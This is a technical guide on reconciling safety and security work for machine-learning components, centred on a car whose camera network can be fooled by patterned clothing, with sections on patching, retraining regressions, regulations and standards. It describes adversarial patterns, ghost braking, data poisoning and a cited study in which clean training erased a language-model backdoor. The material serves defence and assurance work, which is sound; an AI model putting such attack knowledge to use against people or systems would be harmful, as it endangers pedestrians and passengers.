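|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Car | Must not | Move | A person is standing close to it |
| Security | Car | Must | Move | Someone is attacking the passengers |

A person who punches the windows is standing close to the car, so the two constraints conflict. Software that compares only the wording would miss the conflict because the teams describe the situations differently. In the revolving door example, both teams happened to use the word "emergency". The shared vocabulary from the first meeting therefore matters as much as the software.

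The method would also miss the conflict over robust training, because neither requirement forbids an action that the other requires. "Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians" and "withstand patterns on clothing" compete for the capacity of one network, and only an experiment can show how strongly. For learned components, the team should therefore also test each safety requirement before and after every security measure, and each security requirement before and after every safety measure.

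### Removing a conflict by design

Pereira and colleagues suggest that the team resolve a conflict by either redesigning the system or refining where or when the constraints apply so that they no longer conflict. For the revolving door, they refined the constraints so that during an emergency the entry lane stays locked and the guard can unlock the exit lane. They then recommended two separate doors to make this possible. A locked door with a bar that opens it from the inside works on the same principle, because burglars and people escaping a fire come from different sides.

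The example car could begin full braking as soon as the radar and the camera network agree, before the input filter finishes its check, and release the brakes if the filter finds signs of manipulation 0.1 seconds later. The filter would then not delay braking for a real pedestrian. Braking for a false one would slow the car by at most about 3 km/h, too little for a following driver to need to react. If an attacker repeats the trick, the driver feels a series of jolts, and the car can record them for the security team.

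The team still has to decide what happens if the filter gives no result. If the car releases the brakes, an attacker who overloads the filter can prevent the car from braking for a real person. If it keeps braking, the same attacker can cause ghost braking.

Refinement is harder for the trapped robotaxi. The safety constraint could become "never move towards a person", and the security constraint could become "move away slowly if there is a clear path". This would help when a single attacker stands in front of the car and the road behind it is empty, but not when people surround the car.

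It also gives the perception system a new task, because the car has to distinguish an attacker from someone who is banging on the window for help or whose coat is caught in the door. Mistaking either of these people for an attacker could kill them. A remote operator could make the decision instead, but would need a good view of the scene and the authority to move the car.

How engineers should handle cones depends on why cones stop the car, and news reports give different explanations. Mission Local reported that the cars take cones as signs of an emergency, while *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs* (Cuthbertson) says the cars treat cones as construction hazards they cannot pass. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) also mentions cones that obstruct the cameras. If interpretation is the problem, engineers can teach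 the car that a cone on its own bonnet does not mark roadworks. If the cone blocks the cameras, the car should not drive even if it interprets the cone correctly, and the remedy is to mount a camera elsewhere or send someone to remove the cone.

### When "safety first" works and when it fails

Some conflicts remain however the system is redesigned. Teams settle these in advance with a precedence rule, which in safety-critical development usually puts safety first. Kolb and colleagues mention passwords that protect patients' records but hinder staff in an emergency. A hospital can let any doctor open a record in such cases and review the access afterwards, because a breach of confidentiality is serious but less so than a death.

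The rule also settles much of the conflict over documentation. The safety assessor sees the full test results, and the security team decides how to store and transmit them but cannot withhold them. The public gets a summary that omits the patterns that deceive the network. The drawback is that independent researchers can no longer check the details.

The precedence rule works in both examples because the security loss does not directly injure anyone, and an outsider cannot easily trigger the rule. The manufacturer still has to check that the person who asks for the documents is the assessor.

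An attacker can exploit a rule that gives safety priority if the situation that triggers it is easy to create. For example, an intruder can set off a fire alarm to release a locked door, and anyone who knows that a self-driving car always defaults to caution can use a traffic cone to control when and where it stops.

The "safety first" rule also gives no answer when both requirements protect people. The man outside the Waymo was entitled to protection from a moving car, and the passengers were entitled to protection from him. The delay from an input filter can injure a pedestrian, but without the filter, ghost braking, which the HARA graded higher, can injure the occupants of the car behind.

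The locked cockpit door on aircraft is a well-known example of conflict between safety and security (Karanikas, 2018). The lock keeps hijackers out, but it also keeps the crew out if the pilot inside needs help. Lives depend on both stopping hijackers and letting the crew in, so a team that labels the lock a "security measure" and overrides it for safety would have misunderstood the problem.

Johnson and Kelly argue that because safety usually takes precedence, teams oversimplify security, applying safety techniques to it without appreciating why security risks are hard to reduce. A security team that expects to lose every dispute may also stop raising conflicts.

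### A trade-off with a named decision-maker

Neither redesign nor precedence fully resolves the conflict over robust training. The team could run both networks and brake if either detects a pedestrian, which would reduce misses in both situations but cause more ghost braking. Someone would still have to decide how much ghost braking to accept in exchange for fewer misses.

The Architecture Trade-Off Analysis Method (ATAM) is one way to prepare for choosing between conflicting requirements. The system's architects assess how well a proposed design meets each quality goal and where improving one quality worsens another. Johnson and Kelly report that this typically takes four days, and they consider it resource-intensive and most useful during design. A trade-off that emerges only after the network is trained would come too late for this analysis.

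The two teams need a common basis for resolving conflicts, and money is not an accepted one. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) cites a working group's observation that safety engineers do not usually balance risks in financial terms. The group also lists responsibility for assessing the security aspects of safety as an open question. If nobody has that responsibility, whoever sets the training parameters ends up choosing between the safety and security requirements.

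For the example car, the record of the decision could contain:

- the options: ordinary training, robust training, or both networks together
- the measured miss rate and ghost-braking rate for each, with and without the coat
- the estimated rate of attacks at which the preferred option would change
- the objections of the team that disagreed
- the name of the person who decided, who should have authority over both teams
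- the events that reopen the decision, such as the publication of a working pattern

Given the figures above, the decision-maker might keep the ordinary network and work instead on letting the radar trigger braking alone. They would record that the camera network has a 40% chance of missing a targeted victim, and that the decision is valid only while attacks are much rarer than one encounter in 31. A later reviewer could then see the basis for the decision, even if they disagreed with it.

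Someone has to decide within seconds what to do for the trapped passengers, so the manufacturer must assign that authority beforehand. The Autopian asks whether the legal standards for human self-defence can apply to a machine. A remote operator who may move the car towards a person needs the same question answered before the first call.

### One team, two teams, or two teams with fixed meetings

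*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a range of arrangements, from teams that rarely communicate to a single process for both safety and security. Johnson proposes a middle option called "independent co-assurance", in which each team keeps its own methods but exchanges specified information at agreed synchronisation points.

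| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness | Likely result for the input filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged process | Everyone sees both sides of a conflict | Needs people competent in both subjects, and long joint meetings | The team discusses the delay when it proposes the filter |
| Two separate processes | Each team works at full speed with familiar methods | Conflicts appear late, when changes are expensive | Track tests reveal the delay after the filter is finished |
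| Separate processes with synchronisation points | Keeps specialist methods and still exchanges results | Depends on choosing the right moments and the right information | The safety team receives the filter's timing before the design is fixed |

The merged process looks best for finding conflicts, but Johnson and Kelly doubt that most organisations can sustain it. Joint workshops take a lot of time and rely on every participant being competent for the task. An engineer trained only in safety or only in security may also overestimate how well they understand the other field, and so be too confident in a safety argument that an attack could defeat.

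Merging the two assessments can also hide disagreements. A single risk score for accidents and attacks, as in FMVEA, would hide the disagreement about robust training, which separate assessments at least make visible.

### Johnson's Safety-Security Assurance Framework

Johnson's doctoral thesis develops independent co-assurance into the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). One part deals with technical risks and another with the people, organisation and tools on which the technical work depends. The technical part has five steps, shown here for the example car:

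1. **Agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points.** The teams write a dictionary, which may keep separate definitions of "risk" as long as everyone understands how they relate. They also decide when to exchange results, for example before freezing the training data and before releasing new weights.
2. **Model each team's process.** Each team lists its tasks, the information they need and any gaps. The safety team might note that it needs the list of feasible attacks before it rates controllability.
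3. **Model each team's argument.** The safety team sets out why the car is acceptably safe, and the security team why it is acceptably secure, with the evidence for each claim.
4. **Link the results.** The patterned coat in the TARA gets a link to "fails to brake for a pedestrian" in the HARA, and the input filter gets a link to the braking deadline.
5. **Update.** When something changes, the teams follow the links to find out what else is affected.

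In the fourth step, the core of the framework, Johnson requires the teams to argue explicitly that each interaction risk, a risk that passes between safety and security, is under control. If the security team replaces the filter with a slower one, the link between the two teams' arguments shows the safety team which claim to check. Two unconnected documents would not prompt that check.

Johnson tested parts of the framework in several case studies. From published railway documents, Johnson identified six synchronisation points. At one of them, the safety team identifies valuable assets for the security team and receives additions to the hazard records. In a second study, on incident investigation, Johnson identified seven. Neither set of documents contained enough information to plan how real teams would work together at these points, so Johnson suggests adding a joint plan as an explicit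 step.

Another study linked requirements from a safety standard and a security standard by grouping those on the same topic. For timing, for example, it linked a guaranteed maximum response time to the use of time stamps. A team can use these links to decide which requirements to check for interactions, but the links do not establish that one requirement affects the other. Two independent researchers also applied the method, one of them to an autonomous infusion pump, though Johnson had trained them in it.

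The evaluation therefore suggests that people can use SSAF to produce plausible meeting points and links, but it doesn't show that teams who use it find more conflicts or build safer systems. Johnson says the ideal test would compare teams using SSAF with teams using other approaches on real projects, which was not possible within the thesis. The thesis does compare SSAF with other methods, but it relies on Johnson's own ratings of published descriptions, which give SSAF full marks in every category.

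### How the two teams differ

*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) reports a survey in which 95 people who work in safety answered questions about security. They clearly agreed that safety and security staff rarely interact while writing requirements or assessing the finished system, and they agreed that this lack of collaboration harms safety work. They also agreed that safety depends on security, but reached no consensus on whether security depends on safety. These are the perceptions of safety staff only, and security staff might have answered differently.

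Safety and security teams approach problems differently partly because safety engineers are trained to assume a well-meaning operator. When there is a traffic cone on a car's bonnet, a safety engineer may ask how often this happens by accident, while a security engineer may ask who will do it next.

Secrecy can cause conflict because safety staff value openness, while security staff treat concealment as a legitimate protection. A security engineer may know of a pattern that defeats the network but hesitate to put it in a hazard log that hundreds of people can read. The log could instead describe the effect, such as "certain clothing hides pedestrians in about 40% of encounters", and name a person who holds the details, which gives the safety team what it needs for its ratings.

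Menon and Vidalis observe that accidents are usually visible immediately, whereas a security breach can continue unnoticed. Security work therefore puts more emphasis on detection and investigation, and safety work on prevention. Threats also change faster than safety arguments, which causes the most trouble when a certified system that is supposed to stay unchanged needs an urgent update.

The most sensitive difference between the two teams is their authority. Johnson and Kelly describe safety teams as often well established and relatively large, and security teams as small and short of qualified people. If both teams have to attend every joint meeting, the security team may have to skip some, and decisions will then reflect only the views of those who attended. *Exploring the Interrelations Between Safety and Security* likewise treats managing safety and security as a matter of power relations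 between professionals as well as technical trade-offs. Holding fewer meetings, each with a fixed question that both teams must answer, would help the smaller team more than a general instruction to collaborate.

Johnson's case studies come from fields such as rail, medical devices and nuclear regulation, not from companies that train AI models. AI companies have a third group, the engineers who train the network. They choose the data, the target for ordinary accuracy and the amount of robust training, and they may settle the conflict between accuracy and robustness with a single parameter before the safety or security team sees any results. For a learned component, the teams should therefore schedule one synchronisation point before training begins and include the training engineers. There, the safety team would state the highest acceptable miss rate, the security team would name the attacks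 to train against, and the training engineers would say whether they expect one network to meet both requirements.

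## Security patches and frozen certified configurations

A safety approval covers one fixed configuration. For the example car, that means particular sensors, code and network weights, because the tests and arguments behind the approval all concern that combination. If someone publishes a pattern that hides pedestrians from the camera network, the carmaker may want to change the car within days, because otherwise cars stay on the road with a weakness that anyone can look up. But a quick change makes part of the safety evidence out of date.

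### Why a learned component is harder to patch

A patch for ordinary software is often a few lines of code. If the car failed to check an update's signature, programmers would add the check, and engineers could trace which other functions depend on it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025), a comparison of AI and cyber red teaming led by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, contrasts such repairs with adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress on robustness. If a coat keeps the car's network from detecting its wearer, there is no line of code for a programmer to correct. The weakness lies in weights that the network also uses to detect everyone else, so retraining can change the result for any image.

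Security engineers have dealt with lasting weaknesses before. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic between networks on the internet and is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases, the industry blocks known attacks where it can, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds layers of defence.

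They also recommend recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each concrete attack as a separate vulnerability. The carmaker would keep a permanent entry for "printed patterns can hide pedestrians", and open and close a separate entry for each published pattern. Otherwise, someone who closes the entry for one patterned coat may conclude that the hazard analysis no longer needs to cover such coats. Their paper argues for this approach but does not measure how well it works.

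### From the report to a choice of repair

Suppose a researcher privately shows the carmaker a coat pattern that hides its wearer from the camera network 40% of the time, and plans to publish it in 90 days. Sinha and colleagues expect weaknesses like this to need longer disclosure periods than usual and coordination with more parties. Those parties could include other carmakers whose networks started from the same pretrained model.

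The engineers reproduce the effect on a test track and consider an immediate measure. Switching off emergency braking would be fastest, but the car would no longer brake automatically for any pedestrian. Switching it off would make more sense against an attack that causes ghost braking, because the driver can still brake.

The engineers then do an impact analysis to work out what each possible repair would affect. They could either retrain the network on images of the pattern or add a filter, a separate program that searches each image for the published pattern. When the filter finds the pattern where the radar has detected an object, the controller treats the object as a person.

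| | Retraining | Filter beside the network |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights, and possibly any detection | One added program and one rule in the controller |
| Evidence to renew | Miss rates and ghost braking for all kinds of scene | The filter's errors, its computing load and the new rule |
| Effect on the coat | Misses become rarer | The car brakes until someone redraws the pattern |
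| New danger | The network misses people it used to detect | Someone puts the pattern on a metal board and causes ghost braking |

The last entry shows why a security repair needs a safety review. With the filter, a pattern that used to prevent braking triggers it instead, and ghost braking has the higher ASIL. The engineers could let the filter trigger only light braking, which would protect the person in the coat less but also put the car behind at less risk.

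### What retraining does to cases that were right before

Further training can erase abilities that the new data does not exercise. Souly and colleagues found that training language models on clean examples erased a backdoor. A useful ability could fade in the same way. If most of the repair images show coats, the network might get worse at detecting wheelchair users at dusk. The experiment did not involve a camera network, so it gives no estimate of how large the loss would be.

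Average scores can hide such losses. Suppose that the old network misses 700 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 650. The miss rate has fallen from 7% to 6.5%, and both networks meet SMIRK's requirement. But the new network might have found 250 people whom the old one missed, and missed 200 whom the old one found. The engineers should therefore also calculate

regression rate = cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong / cases the old network got right

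In this example it is 200 / 9,300, or about 2.2%. The two averages alone allow anything from 0 to 650 new misses.

The engineers then look at who the 200 people are. If 60 of them use wheelchairs, and the test set contains only 300 wheelchair users, the miss rate for that group may have risen by 20 percentage points while the overall result improved. A release rule should therefore limit the miss rate for each group as well as the average. Some new misses will be borderline cases that change each time the network is retrained. To estimate how many, the engineers can retrain the old network on its old data with a different random start and count the changes.

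A fixed list of test cases that every version must pass is useful, but developers gradually tune the network to it. Fresh recordings reduce this problem.

### Where the time goes

Collecting images of the coat and retraining the network might take a week or two, and most of the remaining time goes into gathering evidence. Suppose the safety argument depends on a rate of at most one ghost braking event per 100,000 km. To support this with 95% confidence, the engineers need to drive about 300,000 km without an event, which would take twenty test cars 30 days at 500 km a day each.

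The engineers can shorten this by replaying stored drives through the new network, if the carmaker kept the raw camera and radar data. A replay cannot show how the whole car responds, so they still need the test track for braking distances and the coat.

The safety team then revises its argument. If the engineers have linked each claim to its evidence, as in Johnson's framework, they can find the claims that rest on the old network's results. Adding the filter leaves the weights unchanged, so most claims about detection in ordinary traffic still hold. After retraining, the team has to support nearly all of them again. Approval by the authority takes additional time.

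Skipping some of the tests to release a patch sooner can cause more misses than it prevents. If retraining weakens the coat as much as robust training did in the earlier example, and attacks are as rare, the patch prevents only three misses per million encounters. If a rushed release has a 1% chance of an unnoticed rise of 0.1 percentage points in the ordinary miss rate, it adds an expected ten misses per million encounters (1% of 1,000). With these invented figures, rushing prevents more misses than it causes only once attacks are more frequent than about one encounter in 30,000. Attacks could become that frequent soon after publication, so the carmaker should decide before then which tests it would skip.

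A sensible compromise is to send the filter, limited to light braking, to all cars before the researcher publishes, and to release the retrained network when its tests are complete.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the carmaker first sends the new network to a small group of cars and watches for problems. Suppose that 1,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, and that the new network doubles ghost braking from one event per 100,000 km to two. After ten days, the carmaker would expect eight events instead of four. Even with the old network, eight or more events would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so ten days is barely enough to detect a doubling.

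Missed pedestrians are harder to count because the car records nothing when the network detects nobody. The carmaker can set the cars to log each case in which the radar tracks an object that the camera network does not detect, and have people review a sample.

The safety team will prefer a small first group and a long wait, while the security team will want the opposite, because every car outside the group keeps the weakness. Once the first cars receive the update, an attacker can also compare the old and new versions, and the difference may reveal exactly which pattern the filter looks for.

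If the new network turns out worse, the carmaker restores the old one, which makes the car vulnerable again to a coat that may by now be on sale. The plan should therefore state in advance how large a rise in ghost braking or logged disagreements triggers a rollback, and what will protect pedestrians afterwards. The filter can stay in place if it works with both networks.

### What regulators allow without a new approval

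Three sets of rules offer partial solutions to the conflict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for some changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

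The guidance considers retraining on new data of the same type a suitable change. A maker of software that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it against manipulated images and specify the tests in advance. But the FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, so it will not cover an unforeseen kind of attack. If the retrained model resists the attack but fails a criterion for ordinary accuracy, the FDA would regard its release as a deviation from the plan, and the manufacturer would probably need a new submission. Healthcare Dive reported that by November 2024 the agency had authorised such plans but no device that adapts by itself.

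UN Regulation 156 (UN, 2021) governs software updates for cars. The carmaker needs a certified update process, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the carmaker has to assess and record whether it affects any system that has type approval (the official approval of a vehicle model) and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. If they do, the carmaker can release the update based on its own assessment. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker needs an extension or a new approval.

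The carmaker might argue that the braking tests still apply after adding the filter, because the old network and its braking rules remain. That argument is much weaker for a retrained network, since the car passed its tests with the old weights. Regulation 156 also requires that a car can return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if a wireless update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the car detect fewer people.

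Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank that received input from Apple and Microsoft among others, explains that a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the original wording of the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed the article.

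It is unclear which repairs to learned components affect compliance. CERRE lists retraining, replaced guardrails and reconfigured filters among the changes that can, and asks regulators for examples of changes that do and do not. It also cites EU product guidance under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a change leaves untouched. This guidance helps with a reconfigured filter but much less with retraining, because engineers can rarely show that retraining has left any kind of detection unaffected.

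Cars are not directly subject to this rule, since the Act leaves them to vehicle approval law. For other products, the rule could discourage repairs. High-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, and Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* notes that the date is still 2 August 2026. To keep the exemption, a provider of an older system might prefer a small filter to a thorough repair.

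| Rule | What may change without new approval | Retraining against an unforeseen attack |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Changes listed in the authorised plan and made by its protocol, as well as changes too minor to need a submission | Probably needs a new submission |
| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that, by the carmaker's recorded assessment, leave type approval unaffected | Probably needs an extension if it alters an approved function |
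| EU AI Act | Changes foreseen in the original assessment, and unforeseen ones that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |

The FDA's approach fits learned components best because it sets the tests before a patch is urgent. It removes the wait for approval but doesn't shorten the testing.

### A small certified core

Engineers can also reduce the conflict by dividing the system. They keep a small, simple core fixed and certify it thoroughly, and put everything that may need frequent changes outside it. The core checks commands from the outer part and rejects dangerous ones. Sinha and colleagues support the principle, writing that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add proper controls.

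In the example car, the core could contain the braking controller, the radar processing and a rule that the car never brakes fully unless the radar detects an object. Because that rule limits ghost braking whatever the camera network outputs, the engineers would not need to prove the rule again each time they retrain the network.

No such rule in the core can guarantee that the car brakes for pedestrians, because only the network recognises them. Each new network therefore needs fresh evidence for the claim "misses no more than 7% of pedestrians", even if the core stays the same. The core could brake for every object that the radar detects, but drivers would soon turn the system off if it stopped for cones. A fixed core is therefore much better at preventing a harmful command than at supplying a missing one.

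The connection between the two parts can also fail even if nobody changes the core. Suppose the controller accepts a detection when the network's confidence exceeds 0.6. A retrained network may be better overall but assign lower confidence to detections of the same people, and the unchanged controller would then ignore some of them. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where a routine update recalibrates a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery. A separate monitoring tool on the ward sets its alarm thresholds from those scores, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The fixed part therefore needs a written statement of the inputs it can handle, and engineers have to test each new network against that statement.

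The core may need patches too. If both parts run on one processor, a flaw in that processor can affect both. Keeping the core small makes patches rarer and easier to check, but the carmaker still needs a tested way to update it.

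## Safety and cybersecurity standards and what they say about machine learning

The rules on changes determine whether a retrained network needs a new approval, but they contain little about how to judge the network itself. Engineers use technical standards for that. Different standards cover different causes of harm, with the main division between safety and cybersecurity, and the patterned coat example involves causes of both kinds.

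### How the standards divide the work

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which concerns harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its second edition (2010) grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) adapts this approach to road vehicles and uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) instead. The maker of the example car therefore works with ISO 26262. A company that put the same camera network into an automated warehouse forklift would start from IEC 61508 or from machinery standards based on it.

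ISO 21448 (2022) adds the hazards that arise without a malfunction.

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Engineers divide a plant into zones and give each a target security level. Level 1 is for casual or accidental violations, level 2 for deliberate attackers with simple means and generic skills, and levels 3 and 4 for attackers with more resources and specialist knowledge. Someone who prints a published pattern on a warehouse vest is roughly a level 2 attacker. But the requirements for each level cover matters such as logins, network traffic and message integrity. The closest requirement to this attack is input validation, and a picture of the patterned vest is a valid image, so the warehouse could meet level 4 even if its forklift failed to detect the vest.

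ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) serves the same purpose for cars. In aviation, the European ED-202A and its US equivalent DO-326A (both 2014) describe how to protect an aircraft against intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. Aviation authorities' definition of such interaction excludes physical attacks and jamming, so these documents probably don't cover a pattern painted beside a runway to mislead a landing camera.

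Four further documents deal with AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes three uses of AI:

- inside a safety function, like the camera network
- in equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, as when a fixed radar rule limits ghost braking
- as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a language model that helps to write the braking code

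TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, will. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes Part 3 as a collection of examples that also covers in general terms how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

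ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specific to AI in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the AI system as a whole and its models under ISO/PAS 8800, and the complete vehicle function, the conventional parts and any AI components that are not models under ISO 26262. By this division, the example car's camera network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while its radar, braking controller and "brake for a pedestrian" function fall under ISO 26262.

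UL 4600, a US standard, requires the developer of an autonomous product to produce a safety case. The standard suits a robotaxi better than the example car, whose driver remains in charge.

These documents differ in force. An ISO or IEC technical report contains information but no requirements. A technical specification or a publicly available specification (PAS) can contain requirements, but committees publish both before they reach the agreement that a full standard needs. A PAS is initially valid for three years, so ISO must decide by the end of 2027 whether to extend, convert or withdraw ISO/PAS 8800. Even a full standard binds a company only if a law, a contract or an approval authority refers to it.

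### What the safety and security teams must tell each other

When Martin and colleagues wrote their study of the hybrid car's battery, ISO 26262 was still in its first edition. They found that it and SAE J3061, the guidebook that preceded ISO/SAE 21434, dealt with contact between safety and security only in an informative way. The second edition of ISO 26262 went further and obliged organisations to keep communication channels open between the two fields. ISO/SAE 21434 contains a matching duty. The main bridging provisions are:

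| Document | What the teams exchange | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Malicious actions among the circumstances in the hazard analysis | During hazard and risk analysis | Including foreseeable malicious actions is mandatory, and the security threat analysis that follows is a recommendation |
| IEC TR 63069 (2019) | Safety needs, security measures and conflicts between them | Throughout the system's life | Advice only |
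| ISO 26262 | For example, a security problem that could violate a safety goal, or competing requirements | No fixed moments | The channels are mandatory, the topics are examples |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | For example, threat scenarios, hazards, goals and conflicting requirements | No fixed moments | The channels are mandatory, the topics are examples |
| ED-202A/DO-326A | Severity of failures from the safety assessment, and security risks in return | During development and certification | Authorities accept it as a way to show compliance |

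Both car standards require the channel but don't specify what it must cover. A carmaker could satisfy an assessor by holding a monthly meeting and keeping minutes, even if the meetings never covered clothing. Johnson's synchronisation points would fill this gap.

IEC TR 63069, which applies to industrial automation, rests on three principles. Security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should be compatible. It also introduces the "security environment", an area where all necessary security measures are in place and working. Safety engineers can then assess a safety function assuming that the security measures around it are effective.

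For an ordinary controller in a locked cabinet, the assumption saves a lot of duplicated work, because the safety engineers need not ask in every line of the analysis whether someone has altered the program. It is much weaker for the forklift's camera, since a worker with permission to be inside the fence can defeat the safety function by wearing a patterned vest, without touching any network. Defences against such patterns are also too unreliable to count as working measures under the assumption. The safety team should therefore list the camera's view as an exception.

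### Which documents cover adversarial inputs, poisoning and updates

Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards, reports and laws by how they treat the limitations of neural networks. Their table is a convenient overview, but several entries need correction:

- They date ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022. The final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) came out on 7 August 2024, and ISO published the finished document that December.
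- They list UL 4600 under 2022, the year of its second edition. The third followed in 2023.
- They list ISO/IEC TR 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, under 2022. Part 1 is a report from 2021, and Part 2 is a full standard from 2023.
- Their text states that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, while their table credits it with covering several of the networks' limitations. Both can be true, because the standard refers to AI algorithms more generally.

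They also credit ISO/SAE 21434 with covering robustness. That overstates its coverage, since the standard is technology-neutral and has no provisions specific to learned components. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) can include adversarial examples if an analyst thinks of them.

*From bits to atoms*, a 2026 survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, still cites the second edition of IEC 61508, the 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 and the third edition of UL 4600 in its October 2026 reference list. This is weak evidence that those editions are current, because authors often cite the edition they know. Committees have been revising IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, so a team starting a project should check the publishers' catalogues for the current editions.

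In the next table, "named" means that the document treats the subject explicitly. "Room" means that a general provision could cover it.

| Document | Adversarial inputs | Poisoned training data | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Room: malicious actions in the hazard analysis | Room | Room: general rules on modifications |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Outside, as nothing malfunctions | Room: suppliers and software tools | Room: change management |
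| ISO 21448 (2022) | The trigger fits, but the attack is excluded | Gaps in the data fit, but the attack is excluded | Room: monitoring in use |
| IEC 62443 (various years) | Room: input validation | Room: secure development | Room: software patches |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Room: TARA | Room: TARA and supplier management | Room: any software update |
| ED-202A/DO-326A (2014) | Mostly outside if the attack is physical | Room | Room: changes to the aircraft |
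| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Named | Room, alongside other malicious input | Room |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Covered through robustness | Room: requirements on data | Named, through measures during operation |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Named | Room: questions about training data | Room: the safety case has to follow changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Named | Named, for data and pre-trained components | Only systems that continue to learn |

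Only the law explicitly covers both adversarial inputs and poisoning. The older safety standards predate most of the research on attacks, and IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence mainly as a technique for correcting faults, which it advises against at SIL 2 and above. The AI safety documents focus on whether a network is good enough for its task. Pavlitska and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 groups properties such as robustness, generalisation, reliability and predictability, and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more variations of the training images. These measures can help against an adversarial pattern on a coat, but ordinary robustness tests would miss a backdoor that activates only beside one yellow sign.

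How useful a "room" entry is depends on the team that uses it. The supplier rules in ISO/SAE 21434 could lead a carmaker to ask who can delete labels at the labelling company, but only if someone regards that company as a supplier that affects cybersecurity. If the purchasing department classes it as an office service, the rules will not prompt the question.

### The patterned coat in each document

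Suppose someone publishes a pattern that hides its wearer from the example car's camera network, and coats printed with the pattern go on sale. The carmaker's engineers apply each of the automotive documents correctly.

Under ISO 26262, the safety team records the missed pedestrian at ASIL B but does not list the coat as a cause, because the standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions and nothing malfunctions here.

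Under ISO 21448, the team can record the coat as a triggering condition, but an engineer who considers it an attack will refer it to someone else.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the next place where someone might record it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what engineers should derive an AI system's safety requirements from. The list includes the definition of the input space (the range of inputs the system has to handle), the desired safety properties, the safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. The requirements depend heavily on how engineers define the input space. If they define it as "pedestrians in any clothing, including printed patterns", they need a requirement that covers the coat and tests to support it. If they define it by the clothing in their recordings of ordinary traffic, the network can meet every requirement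 and still fail to detect the wearer.

ISO/SAE 21434 is the document most likely to lead analysts to the attack, provided they start from the right asset. Analysts who ask how someone could cause a false "no pedestrian" message will probably think of forged software and then of a misleading scene. Those who start from the car's electronic entry points may never consider the scene in front of the camera.

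Developers can therefore comply with both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 and still overlook the coat. The communication duties could close this gap, but only if someone on one side already suspects that the other has missed something.

The same gap can appear again once the cars are on the road. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for continued monitoring of cybersecurity information, so the security team should learn of the published pattern. The safety team may not hear of it unless the two teams share information.

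For a robotaxi, UL 4600 would require the developer to justify the network's behaviour explicitly, including its vulnerability to adversarial inputs. For the forklift, IEC 61508 includes a duty to consider foreseeable malicious actions, so the safety team itself has a reason to list the patterned vest, whereas ISO 26262 gives the car's safety team no such reason.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

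The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, turns some of this into a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with separate paragraphs for accidental and deliberate causes of failure.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use redundancy, such as a back-up or a fail-safe plan. For systems that continue to learn after sale, developers also have to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the next round of training data.

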